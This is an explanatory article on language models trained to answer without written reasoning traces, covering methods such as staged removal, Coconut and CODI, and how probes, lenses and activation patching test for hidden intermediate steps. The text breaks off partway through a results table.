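# Probing hidden states for intermediate steps after reasoning traces are removed

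## What is removed when a model is trained to answer without written reasoning?

Language models get more problems right when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Writing the steps takes time, though, so since 2023 researchers have trained models on written steps and then removed the steps, until the model answers immediately or after computing a few vectors that are never turned into words. Accuracy often falls less than one might expect, so the network must be doing internally at least part of the computation it used to do through the written steps. A small body of research looks for the intermediate values that would otherwise have been written out in the network's hidden states, the vectors computed between question and answer.

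The written steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. An internalised model is one whose training began with reasoning traces and ended without them.

### One small problem, with and without a trace

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, single digits or symbols. It turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that much of this work relies on, has 12 layers, and Mistral 7B has 32. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has one. After the final layer, an output layer turns the vector at the last position into a probability for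 every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces one new token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, used problems like this one:

```
E = 8
D = E - 5
C = D + 2
B = C + 5
A = B - 1
```

The task is to find the value of A. Line by line, the results are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. A model that writes a trace would write D = 3, then C = 5, then B = 10, then A = 9. Each step is a trivial sum because the number it needs is already written. Without the trace, the model has to produce the 9 in a single forward pass over the question.

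Training a model to answer without written reasoning removes a record that people can read and a good deal of computation. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) distinguishes between using a trace as supervision during training and using it as a scratchpad when the model answers. Training a model to internalise its traces keeps the supervision but removes the scratchpad. Each token written there gives the model another pass through all its layers, with the earlier results available as input. In the paper's data, the trace for multiplying two nine-digit numbers is 246 tokens long. Without that trace, GPT-2 Small loses 246 forward passes and still has only 12 layers.

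Given a question x, a model that writes out its reasoning samples a trace z from P(z | x) and then an answer y from P(y | x, z). An internalised model samples y directly from P(y | x), as does a model that never saw a trace, and the two differ only in their training history. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), defines implicit reasoning as generating a hidden trace of internal states and then an answer that depends on it. This definition assumes that the internal states are a trace of reasoning, but every network has internal states on the way to its answer, even one that guesses.

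### Four ways to take the trace away

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) uses three networks. A teacher learns to write reasoning traces in the ordinary way. As it writes, it produces a grid of hidden vectors, with a row for each layer and a column for each trace token. The researchers keep only the diagonal of this grid, which starts at the bottom layer on the first token and moves up through the layers as the trace proceeds, reaching the top layer near the end. A student then learns to answer from the question plus these vectors. Because the teacher is absent at test time, an emulator learns to predict the vectors, one per layer, from the question alone. Finally, the researchers join the emulator and student and train the pair on questions and answers only. The combined model reasons across its layers instead of across written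 tokens.

On four-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small, using the diagonal of the grid gave 100% validation accuracy, against 84.4% for the top row and 29.9% for the first column. For word problems, the researchers had tied each predicted vector to a token of the trace, so they could translate the emulator's predictions back into words. Before the last stage of training, joint training, these words resembled the teacher's steps and GPT-2 Medium solved 9.4% of the validation problems. Afterwards it solved 21.9%, but the words no longer made sense. This is an early hint that a network trained only on the answer drifts away from the steps it started with, although the steps may still have been present in a form that this method could not read.

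Staged removal, the 2024 method of Deng and colleagues, needs no teacher and no emulator. It shortens the trace from the left while training goes on:

1. Train the model on question, full trace and answer, minimising −log P(y, z₁…zₘ | x), where m is the number of trace tokens.
2. At training step t, compute s(t) = ⌊Δ·t/T⌋. T is the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the data), and Δ, set to 8, is the number of tokens to drop per epoch.
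3. Draw a small random extra o with probability proportional to exp(−λo). With λ = 4, o is zero about 98% of the time.
4. Delete the first s(t) + o tokens of the trace, or all of it if it is shorter than that, and train on the tokens that remain plus the answer.
5. Each time the schedule removes a further token, reset the optimiser, whose running averages belong to the old task.
6. Once the trace is empty, carry on training on question and answer.

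For 12 × 34, the trace is "8 4 + 0 6 3", which is 48 plus 360 with the digits of each number reversed. Training removes tokens from the start of the trace, so the 8 goes first, then the 4, then the plus sign. At eight tokens per epoch, a 246-token trace is gone in just under 31 epochs. In the five-equation problem, the model would at some point have to write C = 5 after D = 3 has been removed, so it would have to either hold the 3 internally or get to 5 some other way.

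The training procedure is unstable. In seven-digit multiplication, accuracy briefly fell to zero even with the full procedure, then recovered. It did not fully recover when either the random extra token removal or the optimiser reset was left out, and training did not converge at a removal rate of 16 tokens per epoch. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed.

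*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) also removes the written steps in stages, but replaces them with hidden vectors. Its system, Coconut, takes the final hidden vector at a position and feeds it back as the next input without turning it into a token. Such a vector is called a continuous thought. Training begins with full traces, and in stage k the first k written steps are replaced by k × c continuous thoughts, where c is a fixed number per step. With c = 1, a model in stage two of the five-equation problem would read the question, produce two continuous thoughts and then write B = 10 and A = 9. The training does not require those two thoughts to contain 3 and 5. Hao and colleagues state that the objective rewards a thought for helping to predict the text that follows and does not push it to compress the step it replaced.

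CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, drops the stages. One model practises two tasks side by side: as teacher it writes a trace and an answer, and as student it produces six continuous thoughts and an answer. A further loss pulls the student's hidden vectors towards the teacher's at one position only, the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"):

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD, with L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ |sg[hₗ(teacher)] − hₗ(student)|

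The sum runs over the M layers, and "sg" blocks the gradient on the teacher's side, so this loss moves the student's vectors towards the teacher's and not the reverse. The thoughts themselves have no targets. The researchers delete the last step from the teacher's trace, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step and its vector at the colon would hold little else. In the five-equation problem, the teacher would see D = 3, C = 5 and B = 10, but not A = 9. Leaving the last step in cut GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the matching loss cut it to 24.5%.

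All four methods have results for GPT-2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Method | Source | Never trained on traces | After the method | Writing the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled hidden states | Deng and colleagues, 2023 | 13% | 20% | 41% |
| Staged removal | Deng and colleagues, 2024 | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Coconut | Hao and colleagues, 2024 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| CODI | Shen and colleagues, 2025 | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% |

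The baselines differ between rows, so small gaps between methods mean little. The figures also come from models that were small when the papers appeared, so they don't show what a current system can do without written reasoning. The same applies to the multiplication results that made staged removal known, in which GPT-2 Small reached 99% on nine-digit by nine-digit problems, compared with 0% when trained on bare answers. After staged removal, Mistral 7B solved 51% of GSM8K, compared with 38% when trained without traces and 68% when it wrote the trace out.

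Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, came close to the published GPT-2 figures. They got 33.1% for Coconut, which they trained themselves, and 42.2% for CODI, using its released checkpoint. On the larger Llama-3.2-1B, their Coconut model reached only 35.7%, compared with the published 45.3%. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces both methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer but still small model.

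Models trained to replace written reasoning with continuous thoughts get much of the traces' benefit during training. On logic puzzles, the thoughts themselves probably don't explain the gains. Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about chains of category membership, compared with 76.7% for a model trained without traces. But when Hao and colleagues ran the same staged training without continuous thoughts, the model still reached 95.5%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could each answer directly, with a written trace, or with continuous thoughts. On the logic puzzles, Coconut did no better with its thoughts than without them, and CODI's scores with and without them differed by at most 0.4 points. On GSM8K, the effect of the thoughts ranged from a gain of 5.9 points to a loss of 2.4, depending on the method and base model.

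### Where a step could go

If the network still computes D = 3, it must represent the 3 somewhere. The intermediate values might appear in the later layers at the last position of the prompt, with 3 partway up the stack, 5 a few layers higher, and then 10 and 9. The 2023 distillation method more or less builds in this arrangement, since it packs the teacher's reasoning into a single column of states. Yu reports a similar arrangement in a Mistral 7B model that internalised its reasoning through staged removal of the written steps. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps can be computed this way, because each step has to finish below the layer where the next one begins.

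The 3 might instead be at an earlier token position. By the end of the second line, the network has read everything it needs to compute 3. It can do so there, then fetch the 3 by attention at the end of the third line and compute 5. Deng and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that removing the trace from the right worked much worse than removing it from the left. They reasoned that steps from the start of a trace can spread out over the whole input, while steps from its end have to fit into the few positions before the answer. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in a network trained by staged removal on four-digit multiplication. The network stores products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieves them when needed. It has two layers, which leaves hardly any room to compute successive steps at one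 position.

Latent reasoning models such as Coconut and CODI also have continuous thoughts that can be probed. Each thought comes from a full forward pass, so one could contain the 3 and the next the 5, much like written steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found intermediate results in these thoughts for short problems.

A network can use more than one of these places. A researcher who probes only the last position will miss a value stored three lines earlier, so a negative result there does not show that the value is absent from the network.

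### Internalised, prompted, or never taught

An ordinary model told to give only the answer can still reason in writing, although its output looks the same as an internalised model's and people easily confuse the two. When asked to think step by step, the Qwen2.5 models that Yu tested solved nearly all of his equation problems.

Yu compared a model prompted to answer directly with one trained to internalise its reasoning. The prompted model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, got 65.2% of the five-equation problems right, while the trained Mistral 7B got 4.8%. Yet Yu could follow intermediate results through Mistral's layers and could hardly detect them in Qwen once a problem had more than one. He concluded that trained models do compute the steps and that prompted models may be relying on experience. The experiment is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of training. The models come from different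 families and differ tenfold in size, and Qwen ran in 4-bit precision, with the hidden states of neighbouring layers averaged in pairs. Yu also looked only at the last token of the prompt, so the design would largely miss any steps Qwen works out at earlier positions.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, giving it only questions and final answers. When the equations were always in order, it reached 100% accuracy on chains of up to five steps, the longest in its training data, and nearly 90% on chains of seven. Activations carrying the intermediate results moved diagonally, up the layers and along the positions. A network can therefore learn to work in steps without being shown any, so finding steps in an internalised model does not establish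 that they came from the trace. The natural control is a model trained on answers alone, but on other tasks such a model fails to learn. Bai and colleagues got under 1% on four-digit multiplication with answer-only training, against 100% with staged removal of the trace.

### What may have become of the steps

In the simplest outcome, the network still performs the same steps, computing 3, 5 and 10 in order on the way to 9 and using each result to get the next.

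A network trained to answer without written reasoning may replace the steps it was taught with different ones. To compute 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, for example, it could add up the changes first (−5 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 1), then add 1 to 8 and get 9 without ever computing the running totals 3, 5 or 10. Bai and colleagues found products of digit pairs in a real network, even though its training traces had multiplied the whole first number by one digit at a time. Researchers who looked only for the taught steps would wrongly conclude that such a network computes no intermediate steps.

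Training may also remove only some of the steps. In Liang and Pan's CODI models, all the intermediate results were present for problems of two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two were present for problems of four or more. More could be lost when a trace records a search, including its dead ends, because some of the states explored are not on the path to the solution.

Finally, the model may instead have learned a shortcut that gives right answers on familiar problems without computing the steps needed to solve such problems in general. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the equations in training, their model learned to chain the numbers directly, and it failed when a variable came after the minus sign, as in D = 5 − E.

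The distinction between a shortcut and a different set of steps is not sharp. Adding up the changes is a sound method for Yu's problems, because he builds every line as the previous variable plus or minus a number. The same method gives a wrong answer if a problem includes a line like D = 5 − E. Accuracy on the original problems doesn't show whether a network adds up the changes or computes 3, 5 and 10 in turn. Finding out requires reading the activations, or changing them and seeing what happens to the answer.

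## How can a hidden step be detected, and what does each test prove?

Researchers mainly use three methods to look for hidden steps. They read values from a network's activations with the logit lens or a linear probe, or they change the activations with activation patching and measure the effect on the answer. Reading a value shows that it is available somewhere in the network, but researchers need an intervention such as patching to show that the answer depends on it.

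One small problem, of the kind Liang and Pan gave their CODI models, is enough to compare the methods. The question contains three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the model has to compute:

s₂ = x₁·x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂·x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 7, the first step gives 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the second gives 5 × 7 + 1 = 36. The intermediate result, 5, appears in neither the question nor the answer.

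### The logit lens

The logit lens applies a model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer than usual, to see what the model would predict if its computation stopped there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, give the formula as

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ, and W_U is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are raw scores called logits, which softmax turns into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

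Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this made-up example uses two. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows (2, 0) for "5", (0, 2) for "36" and (−1, 1) for "25". A middle-layer vector of (2, 1) gives scores of 4, 2 and −1, so "5" gets a probability of about 88%. If the vector has become (1, 3) a few layers later, the scores are 2, 6 and 2, and "36" gets about 96%. Researchers hope to find this pattern, in which an intermediate result becomes likely first and the answer then replaces it.

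In Liang and Pan's two-step model, the correct value of s₂ had a mean probability between 0.359 and 0.709 at each of the six continuous thoughts. Guessing among the 50 possible values would give 0.02.

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that a middle-layer vector is already in the format the output layer expects. Often it isn't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method failed to produce plausible predictions for the model families BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

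logits_ℓ = W_U(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens, and the features that most influence its output also influence the model.

For finding hidden steps, though, the training target is a drawback, because the translation is trained only to predict the 36, not to show the 5. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. The tuned lens is better suited to finding when a model reaches its answer than how it computes that answer.

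Gurnee and colleagues introduced a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, in 2026. It estimates how a small change to a vector would alter the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones, averaged over many prompts. It can therefore detect a value that affects later output even if that value is not the model's next token. It works best in the middle of the network, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 means between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. All these lenses show single tokens, so a number split into several tokens may appear only in part.

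### The linear probe

A linear probe learns where to look. The researcher runs the network on many problems, saves the vector at one layer and position, labels each vector with the correct value of s₂, and fits

ŷ = g(W h + b)

to predict the label. For regression, g leaves the result unchanged. For classification it is softmax, with one score for each possible value. If a two-entry vector is (0.5, 3), and training has arrived at the weights (10, 0) and b = 0, the probe returns 10 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 5. It doesn't matter whether the output layer could have read that entry. In Liang and Pan's model, the probe's confidence in s₂ came close to 1 at all six continuous thoughts, well above the logit lens's probabilities.

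This flexibility also causes false positives, because a probe can do some of the computation itself. Suppose the step were 6 + 9, and the network had only copied the inputs into the vector as (6, 9). A probe with the weights (1, 1) would return 15, although the network had never added anything. More generally, if a vector contains x₁u + x₂v, where u and v point in different directions, a regression can usually find weights that extract x₁ + x₂. A linear classifier can also add, by giving each candidate s the score 2s(x₁ + x₂) − s². For 6 and 9, the scores are 224 for 14, 225 for 15 and 224 for 16, so it picks 15. Decoding a sum is therefore weak evidence that the network did the adding, and this caveat applies to the running sums that Bai and colleagues decoded from their multiplication network.

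A product is better evidence, because a weighted sum of two numbers cannot multiply them. However, if x₁ and x₂ are random digits from 0 to 9, the best linear estimate of their product, 4.5x₁ + 4.5x₂ − 20.25, explains 83% of the variance. A regression that explains 83% of the variance in a product may therefore reflect only the inputs. A linear classifier can also compute the product from the inputs alone if the network gives each number its own separate pattern. The classifier can assign each pattern the logarithm of its number, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers.

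Modular results are harder to fake. Consider four versions of the first step:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁·x₂ + 1 | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 49 | 49 | 2402 | 2 |
| 1 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

Suppose the vector holds the two inputs separately. A linear probe's preference for "2" over "0" is then the sum of one number that depends only on x₁ and another that depends only on x₂. To get all four rows right, the preference must be positive in the top two rows and negative in the bottom two. But each pair of rows has the same inputs, 1 and 49 in each column, so the preferences add up to the same total for both pairs, and the probe must get at least one row wrong. The same argument works for any a and b combined with 50 − a and 50 − b, unless a·b is a multiple of 25. Such a probe can be right on at most 78% of the 2,500 possible input pairs. If a linear probe reads s₂ correctly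 95% of the time, the network must already have combined the inputs in some way.

### Controls for an overactive probe

A probe can also score well by memorising labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, using vectors from ELMo, an older language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe could learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

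A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Barez and colleagues distinguish information that a representation encodes from information that a sufficiently complex probe can compute from it.

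For the two-step problem, the equivalent control would assign each pair (x₁, x₂) a random number from 0 to 49 in place of s₂. A researcher can also hold out pairs, for example by training the probe on 2,000 of the 2,500 pairs and testing it on the other 500. Hewitt and Liang note that memorised random labels do not help with words missing from the training data, and they would not help with unseen pairs either. But holding out pairs does not detect a probe that does the addition itself, because addition works equally well on new pairs.

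An untrained network provides another baseline, because random weights still mix the inputs, sometimes in ways a probe can exploit. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network built on ELMo's word vectors (96.3%) as on ELMo's trained second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 against 31.4). This suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

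Probes for reasoning steps can also score well by relying on position, since certain values or outcomes may be more common at certain positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on hidden states from reasoning traces to separate successes from failures. One of its controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link to individual questions. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained its control probes on whole sequences of labels from other inputs. On three state-tracking tasks, their accuracy stayed at about 50%, 24% and 18%, as expected from position alone, while the real probes scored between 94% and 100%.

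*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task may be a poor match for the task it is supposed to check, because the best model for a task with random labels is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not cleanly remove the probe's own contribution. Selectivity is still worth reporting, but it isn't conclusive without the other baselines.

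### What a negative result can miss

Probes and lenses can also miss a value that is stored at another position. In Liang and Pan's model, the last input, x₃, was not decodable at any of the six continuous thoughts. But a probe at the position where the model gives its answer assigned x₃ a probability of about 0.85, because attention carried it there directly.

A test can also miss an intermediate value by assuming the wrong format. The logit lens misses values that the output layer cannot decode, and a linear probe can miss values that the network encodes nonlinearly. A more complex probe may recover them, but then it is harder to rule out that the probe computed them itself. So when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the result needs stricter controls before anyone concludes that the network encodes the value.

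### Activation patching

Neither reading method shows whether later layers use a value. The value might be left over from earlier processing, or the network might have computed it for some other purpose. Activation patching tests whether later layers use it by copying an activation from one run into another.

Take the inputs 6, 9 and 7 as the clean question, with the answer 36. Changing the 9 to a 4 gives a corrupted question, for which s₂ is 25 and the answer is 26. A basic experiment then has three runs:

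1. Run the model on the clean question and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted question and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted question again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved clean one. Let the rest of the network carry on as usual.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-specialists, explains the same three runs with landmarks. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the "The Eiffel Tower is in" run into this one changes the completion to "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the city.

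To measure the effect, researchers choose a metric M and calculate how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs the patch closes:

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

For the two-step problem, M could be the logit of 36 minus the logit of 26. If M is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 75%. Barez and colleagues point out that this ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ.

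In activation patching, putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The results can differ. If a network needs two components at once, restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. A patch that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the relevant information is somewhere else, although *PatchLens* concludes that it does.

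Liang and Pan patched clean activations into runs with a corrupted x₂. Patching the position just before the first continuous thought, after the second of the model's three layers, restored all the answers. Patching the first thought restored about 80%, and patching the second in the earlier layers restored about 70%. Patching the later thoughts restored none, even though s₂ was decodable at each.

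Restoring the answer still doesn't reveal which value the patch carried. The activation might have contained only the input 9, leaving later layers to compute the 5. A better test takes the activation from a question that differs in every number and predicts the new answer. Suppose the donor question has the inputs 3, 4 and 9, so that its s₂ is 13 and its answer is 18. Patching its activation into the run on 6, 9 and 7 could produce several telling results:

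| What the activation carries | Calculation after the patch | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediate result, 13 | 13 × 7 + 1 = 92 | 42 |
| Only the second input, 4 | 6 × 4 + 1 = 25, then 25 × 7 + 1 = 176 | 26 |
| The donor's finished answer | none | 18 |

An answer of 42 rules out the other two explanations in the table, but the activation could still carry both donor inputs, 3 and 4, for later layers to multiply. To narrow the possibilities further, a researcher can replace only the part of the vector that a probe uses to read s₂. Barez and colleagues describe this combination of probing and patching as a way to test whether the model uses the information a probe has found.

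Liang and Pan also swapped states between questions with different values of s₂. This flipped the predictions mainly at the position before the thoughts and at the first two thoughts. Because the paired questions shared the same x₃, transferring s₂ would have had the same result as transferring the donor's finished answer. Their other experiments suggest that the swaps did not transfer a finished answer. When x₃ was the corrupted input, patching in clean thoughts never restored the answer, so the thoughts do not seem to carry anything that depends on x₃.

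### Decodable but unused, and used but unreadable

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, compared the logit lens directly with a patching test that predicts a specific new answer. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network from scratch on invented facts and on questions that chain two facts. Each fact links an entity and a relation to another entity, as "France" and "capital" would lead to "Paris". A two-hop question gives an entity and two relations and asks where they lead, without naming the entity in between. The network never saw reasoning traces, so it is neither an internalised model nor one prompted to answer directly.

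The patching test copied the vector at the first relation in one question to the same place in another. It succeeded only if the network then applied the second question's final relation to the first question's intermediate entity. This worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation.

The intermediate entity could usually be decoded before the network could do two-hop reasoning, and this changed little as it learned. In the first stage of training, the network memorised its data and could answer almost no new two-hop questions, and patching almost never succeeded. But the logit lens at layer 5 already recovered the intermediate entity 92.1% of the time for facts that appeared in the training chains. This rose to 98.8% once the network could answer new combinations of those facts, and to 99.9% in the last stage of training.

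This is largely because the network was also trained on individual facts, so after reading an entity and a relation, it had to predict the entity they lead to. Later tokens cannot affect earlier vectors, so the vector at the first relation is the same whether or not a second relation follows. The logit lens was therefore detecting the answer to a one-step question, which the network had not yet learned to use any further.

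Some facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a chain. In the middle stage, the network could not yet chain these facts, but the logit lens recovered 81.3% of their intermediate entities, compared with 98.8% for facts that had appeared in chains. Ye and colleagues say there was no significant difference in decodability between the two kinds of fact at this point. That fits the results of their other reading method, which lets the rest of the network process the vector first and gave 99.9% and 98.6%, but it is harder to reconcile with the logit lens figures. By either method, most of the entities were decodable before the network could use them.

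They also found the opposite mismatch. In another version, they removed the single facts that made up the training chains but kept the two-hop questions. If the network represented intermediate entities in a form its output layer could read, it should have been able to answer the missing one-step questions. It answered some of them early in training, but that ability then declined while accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. The network therefore seems to have moved to a form that later layers could use but the output layer could not read.

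A trained probe might still have found the entity. In the main experiment, vectors for the same intermediate entity pointed in increasingly similar directions as two-hop accuracy rose, and a linear probe needs a consistent direction. But similar vectors don't prove that the model uses the entity either. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors became similar first and two-hop accuracy rose later.

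### How patching can mislead

Networks often have more than one route to an answer. If two components each hold a copy of s₂, corrupting one leaves the other intact and the answer may not change. A normally inactive component may also compensate when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, enough to make an important component look minor.

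Patching can miss a step when the model stores redundant copies of it. In Liang and Pan's model, patching the third or fourth thought on its own restored nothing. They also blocked attention from the answer position to all the thoughts and the markers around them, which cut accuracy to 3.8%. Reopening attention to any one of the first four thoughts then recovered most of the accuracy. The third and fourth thoughts therefore contain a usable copy of s₂, but a single clean copy presumably makes little difference while the others are still corrupted.

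Removing information has a similar problem. A researcher can take the direction w along which a probe reads a value and subtract that part of the vector:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing part of a hidden state changes the answer, that part probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the network may have another copy of the value, possibly in a different direction of the same vector. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the information is necessary. Fitting a new probe after the removal would at least show whether the value can still be decoded.

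Interventions can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, in which case the resulting errors may not be good evidence of how it normally works. Replacing activations with zeros is especially crude. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from a similar question, which tend to stay closer to the network's normal activations and change fewer things at once. Even then, the patched vector comes from a different run than the activations at all the other positions, so it may not fit with them.

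A patch that damages the computation can appear to restore it partially. Suppose again that the logit of 36 minus the logit of 26 is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that destroys the computation and makes all tokens equally likely brings the difference to 0. The formula then gives 50% recovery, although the patch has supplied no information about 36. Checking the probability of the correct answer, or the individual logits, exposes the mistake.

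### What would justify saying that a model computes a step

Convincing evidence for s₂ would start with a probe that predicts it on combinations of inputs missing from the probe's training data. The probe should clearly outperform the same probe trained on random labels, the same probe applied to an untrained network, and any linear probe given only the separate inputs. If the step is an ordinary sum, the last of these is very hard to beat, so most of the evidence has to come from interventions.

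The value also has to appear before the answer, either in a lower layer or at an earlier position that feeds into the answer. Otherwise it could be a by-product. Given the answer 36 and x₃ = 7, one can work backwards to s₂ = 5, because 5 is the only number from 0 to 49 that gives 36 in the second step. If a network reached 36 another way, its hidden states could still contain enough information for a flexible probe to do the same.

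Finally, changing the value has to change the answer as predicted. Replacing 5 with 13 should produce 42, and similar replacements should produce the predicted answers across many questions with different values of x₃. A drop in accuracy is not enough, since almost any damage can cause one. Researchers can apply a similar check to a whole decoded trace by changing a number in the question and predicting which decoded steps should change. If the answers keep matching the predictions, the model computes the step and uses it, at least on the kind of question tested.

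## Do intermediate results appear in order through the layers?

Intermediate results seem to appear in order through the layers of at least one internalised model, as long as the problem is short. The evidence comes from the experiment in which Yu gave chains of equations, like the one that starts with E = 8, to the internalised Mistral 7B and to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to answer directly.

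### Yu's probes

Yu varied the numbers to make 2,000 problems. He first drew every result at random from 0 to 19, then worked out what each line had to add or subtract to produce it. Every value was therefore about equally common at every step, and a random guess would be right 5% of the time. He left out negative results because his early probes had predicted them less accurately. He counted the opening assignment as a step, so a five-step problem contains four additions or subtractions.

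For each problem, Yu saved the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. He trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for every layer and every step, with one output for each of the 20 possible values. Five-step problems and Mistral's 32 layers therefore required 160 probes. He used 1,600 problems for training and 400 for testing. If the probe for the third step does well at layer 25, Yu concludes that the model has calculated the third result by that layer.

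In the internalised Mistral, the results became decodable one after another, with each result's decodability starting to rise once the previous one's had climbed. The sequence shifted to later layers in longer problems. Decodability of the second result, the first the model has to calculate, began to rise steeply at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model began to calculate the early results, but no layers remained for the fourth and fifth, and its answers were about as accurate as guesses.

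If each sum took a fixed number of layers, the model would run out of layers on long problems, but the first sum would still start at the same layer. Perhaps the last position has to work back from A to B to C until it reaches a line with a known value, which would take more layers in a longer chain, but Yu did not test this.

In the prompted Qwen, the probes could read the first value and the final answer in the later layers, but hardly any of the values in between, especially in longer problems. The answer became decodable abruptly in the last layers, without the previous step becoming decodable first. Yu speculated that the model guesses from rich experience. But Qwen must have been calculating somehow, not just remembering the problems, because it solved most of the five-step problems and there are 3.2 million combinations of five results between 0 and 19.

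A model that added up the changes first and then applied the total to the starting value would skip the values in between, which would fit the probe results. Lin and colleagues found that their own small GPT-2 and leading models of the time struggled when a variable came after the minus sign, as one would expect if the models were combining the numbers directly. Yu's problems never put a variable after a minus sign.

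### Could the probes have done the sums?

All of Yu's steps are additions and subtractions, which a linear probe can compute itself. If the 8 reached the last position at layer 15 and the −5 at layer 20, a probe could read D = 3 from layer 20 onwards even if the network never did the subtraction. The ordered curves would then show the order in which the inputs arrive, not the order in which the network computes results. Yu reports no control probes that would help rule this out. He also reports no interventions, so the experiment shows that the values are decodable but not whether the model uses them.

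His test set was also a weak check on memorisation. There are only 400 possible pairs of first and second results, and 1,600 random training problems would cover about 98% of them, so a probe that had memorised the training pairs would rarely be tested on a new one.

### The same problems in a different form

Yu also gave both models the problems with the equations in reverse order, and with every number divided by ten. Neither change makes the arithmetic harder, and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes still got nearly everything right when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, accuracy (in %) looked like this:

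| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, internalised | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B, internalised | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
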